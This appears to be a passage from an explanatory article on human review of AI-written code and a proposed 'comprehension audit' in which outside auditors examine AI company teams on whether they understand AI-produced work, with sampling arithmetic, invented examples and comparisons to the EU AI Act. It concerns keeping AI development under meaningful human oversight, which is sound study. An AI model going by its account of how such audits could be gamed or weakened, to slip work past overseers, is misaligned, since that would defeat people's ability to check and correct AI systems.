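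AI reviews also do less to spread understanding. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, whereas people also asked why the author had done something or explained how the project worked. Projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions made by people and 16.6% of those made by agents.

Some reviewers now decide whether to read a contribution by looking for signs that a person understands it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. They did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change that fitted the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to work out what the contributor should have explained. The paper also cites a study of 1,000 popular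 projects, 118 of which had policies on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

### Too much to read before it is too hard to read

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI-written code to become a problem before its difficulty does, because AI can write far more code while people have no more time to read it. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its Claude models write it. Developers under pressure to use the extra output may then approve changes without understanding them.

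There are signs that this is already happening. Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output. That person doesn't have to understand the output to approve it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. People who stop reading code may also get worse at reading it, as the programmers with an AI assistant did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

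The repository figures support the first part of this argument, that human attention is spread more thinly. They don't show that reviewers now miss more bugs, and they can't show whether difficulty will become a problem soon afterwards. Volume and difficulty are also hard to separate, because a backlog of unread code can make even simple changes hard to understand. A change usually relies on earlier code, and if nobody has read that code, the reviewer lacks knowledge needed to judge the change.

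This limits any plan to teach reviewers before they judge. Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week and needs 30 minutes for each change, so they can review 60 a week. AI then raises the number of changes from 60 to 170 a week, roughly the growth Bodkin and colleagues measured.

| Approach | Changes reviewed per week | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 60 | 35% |
| A half-hour lesson before every change | 30 | 18% |
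| One ten-hour course that cuts each review to 20 minutes | 60 in the first week, then 90 | 35%, then 53% |

The figures are invented, but they show that a lesson is worth the time only if it is useful for many outputs. A course on how the program is organised might be worth it, while a lesson on one unusual function probably wouldn't be. Even with the course, the team would leave nearly half of the changes unread. It would have to rely on automatic checks for those, read a sample of them or slow the AI down. The official would face this problem only if the health authority began to receive hundreds of recommendations.

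Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to keep people responsible for AI systems' work and to test whether those people understand it. They oppose letting AI systems review each other's work without people until someone has made a strong case that AI review is adequate. They point out that advocates of fully automated research themselves describe its safety as an unsolved problem.

### Examining the people as well as the code

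The proposed comprehension audit is a kind of oral examination. Independent auditors with expert technical skills would work inside an AI company for months. They would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for them to learn what they should already know.

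The people responsible could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one of them would have to give a good answer to each important question. The depth of understanding required would depend on the subject.

| Required depth | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | design, how the code behaves, how the team did the work | detailed answers, including how the work can fail |
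| Familiarity | main findings, analysis of results | that they know the findings and have considered them with care |
| Limited | the inside of an AI model, root causes of its behaviour | no more than experts in the field generally know |

In one invented example, a team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes on the best. AI agents wrote about 70% of its code. The team leader describes the design well, then says that the program leaves out any test run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore be selected for results it never produced, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every pull request.

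The gap appeared only after a follow-up question, much as the official's did when a colleague asked about younger women. A fixed list of questions would probably have missed it.

A team that failed would have to stop developing the work, and the company could not release anything that depended on it until the auditors had confirmed that the team understood it. After repeated failures, a whole department could lose its permission to release products, and the company might have to withdraw earlier releases. For gaps in less important areas, auditors could give a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement. Teams could appeal, but the restrictions would normally stay in force during the appeal.

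The auditors could examine only a sample. If a quarter of all pieces of work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, 17 audits would have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Random audits are therefore better at revealing a general loss of understanding than at finding a single team that has lost it.

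#### Two other standards for understanding

Bodkin and colleagues build on Lin and colleagues (2026), who propose a minimum level of understanding, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. Lin and colleagues would test people regularly without AI help and have institutions act if understanding fell too low. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the proposal doesn't specify how to apply the threshold to the most advanced AI or which work must stop when people fall below it. The audits are an attempt to supply those details.

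Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a requirement for a system's design. A developer could meet it with clear displays and instructions, even if a particular overseer never learned to use them. A comprehension audit would test people's understanding, and those people would be the ones who build an AI system rather than the ones who use it. The two could be combined. For instance, the health authority could buy a system that complies with Article 14 and still examine its official before letting the official approve anything.

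### Cost, gaming and what counts as enough

No AI company has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. That is little staff time for a large company, but few people have the necessary expertise, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the method may be hard to extend beyond the leading developers.

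The pause after a failure could cost far more than the audit. A company racing its rivals would be tempted to weaken the standard or pressure the auditors. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies also have their own reasons to keep track of their work, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But neither company has agreed to let those evaluators test its staff. Bodkin and colleagues concede that common rules with outside enforcement would be the strongest protection, ideally with auditors the company can't choose.

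People might also cheat by cramming or by getting answers from an AI during the meeting. The short notice, the follow-up questions and the ban on AI answers should make this harder. Auditors would also look for records showing that the team understood the work when it approved it. Failing would not affect anyone's pay or career, which would reduce the temptation to cheat. A team that studied its code just before an audit would at least understand it afterwards. The larger risk is that teams learn to give good answers about design while knowing little else, as in the invented example.

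Deciding how much understanding is enough is harder. Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, so everyone would fail a strict standard. Bodkin and colleagues avoid this by asking for no more understanding of a model's inner workings than the field already has. For everything else they rely on the auditors' judgement, and they acknowledge that their grading rules are immature.

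Their pilot would check whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. This is a weak test if gaps are rare. If each auditor picked 5% of cases at random and reported gaps only in those, they would still agree about 90% of the time, because both would usually report nothing. A measure that subtracts chance agreement would be more informative.

Pooling a team's knowledge could also hide a problem. If one person understands how the program scores test runs and another understands how it picks a winner, the team can answer questions about each part. But the error may lie in how the parts work together, which perhaps nobody understands. Auditors could guard against this by asking one person to trace a single case through the whole system.

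Finally, a team can understand its work and still judge it badly. In a second invented example, an engineer gets a strange result, reruns the test, reports only the second run and can't justify discarding the first. The auditors pass the team because the engineer recognises the weakness when they ask about it. Bodkin and colleagues want to keep failures of understanding separate from errors of scientific judgement. This makes the grades easier to interpret, but an overseer's job is to notice such errors before anyone asks.

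Researchers could find out how much this matters by planting known bugs in AI-written changes, as Fregnan and colleagues did in the changes they used, and recording whether reviewers who pass an audit catch more of them than reviewers who fail. A large difference would help auditors decide how much understanding to require. If reviewers who pass catch no more bugs, a halt after every failed audit would be hard to justify.
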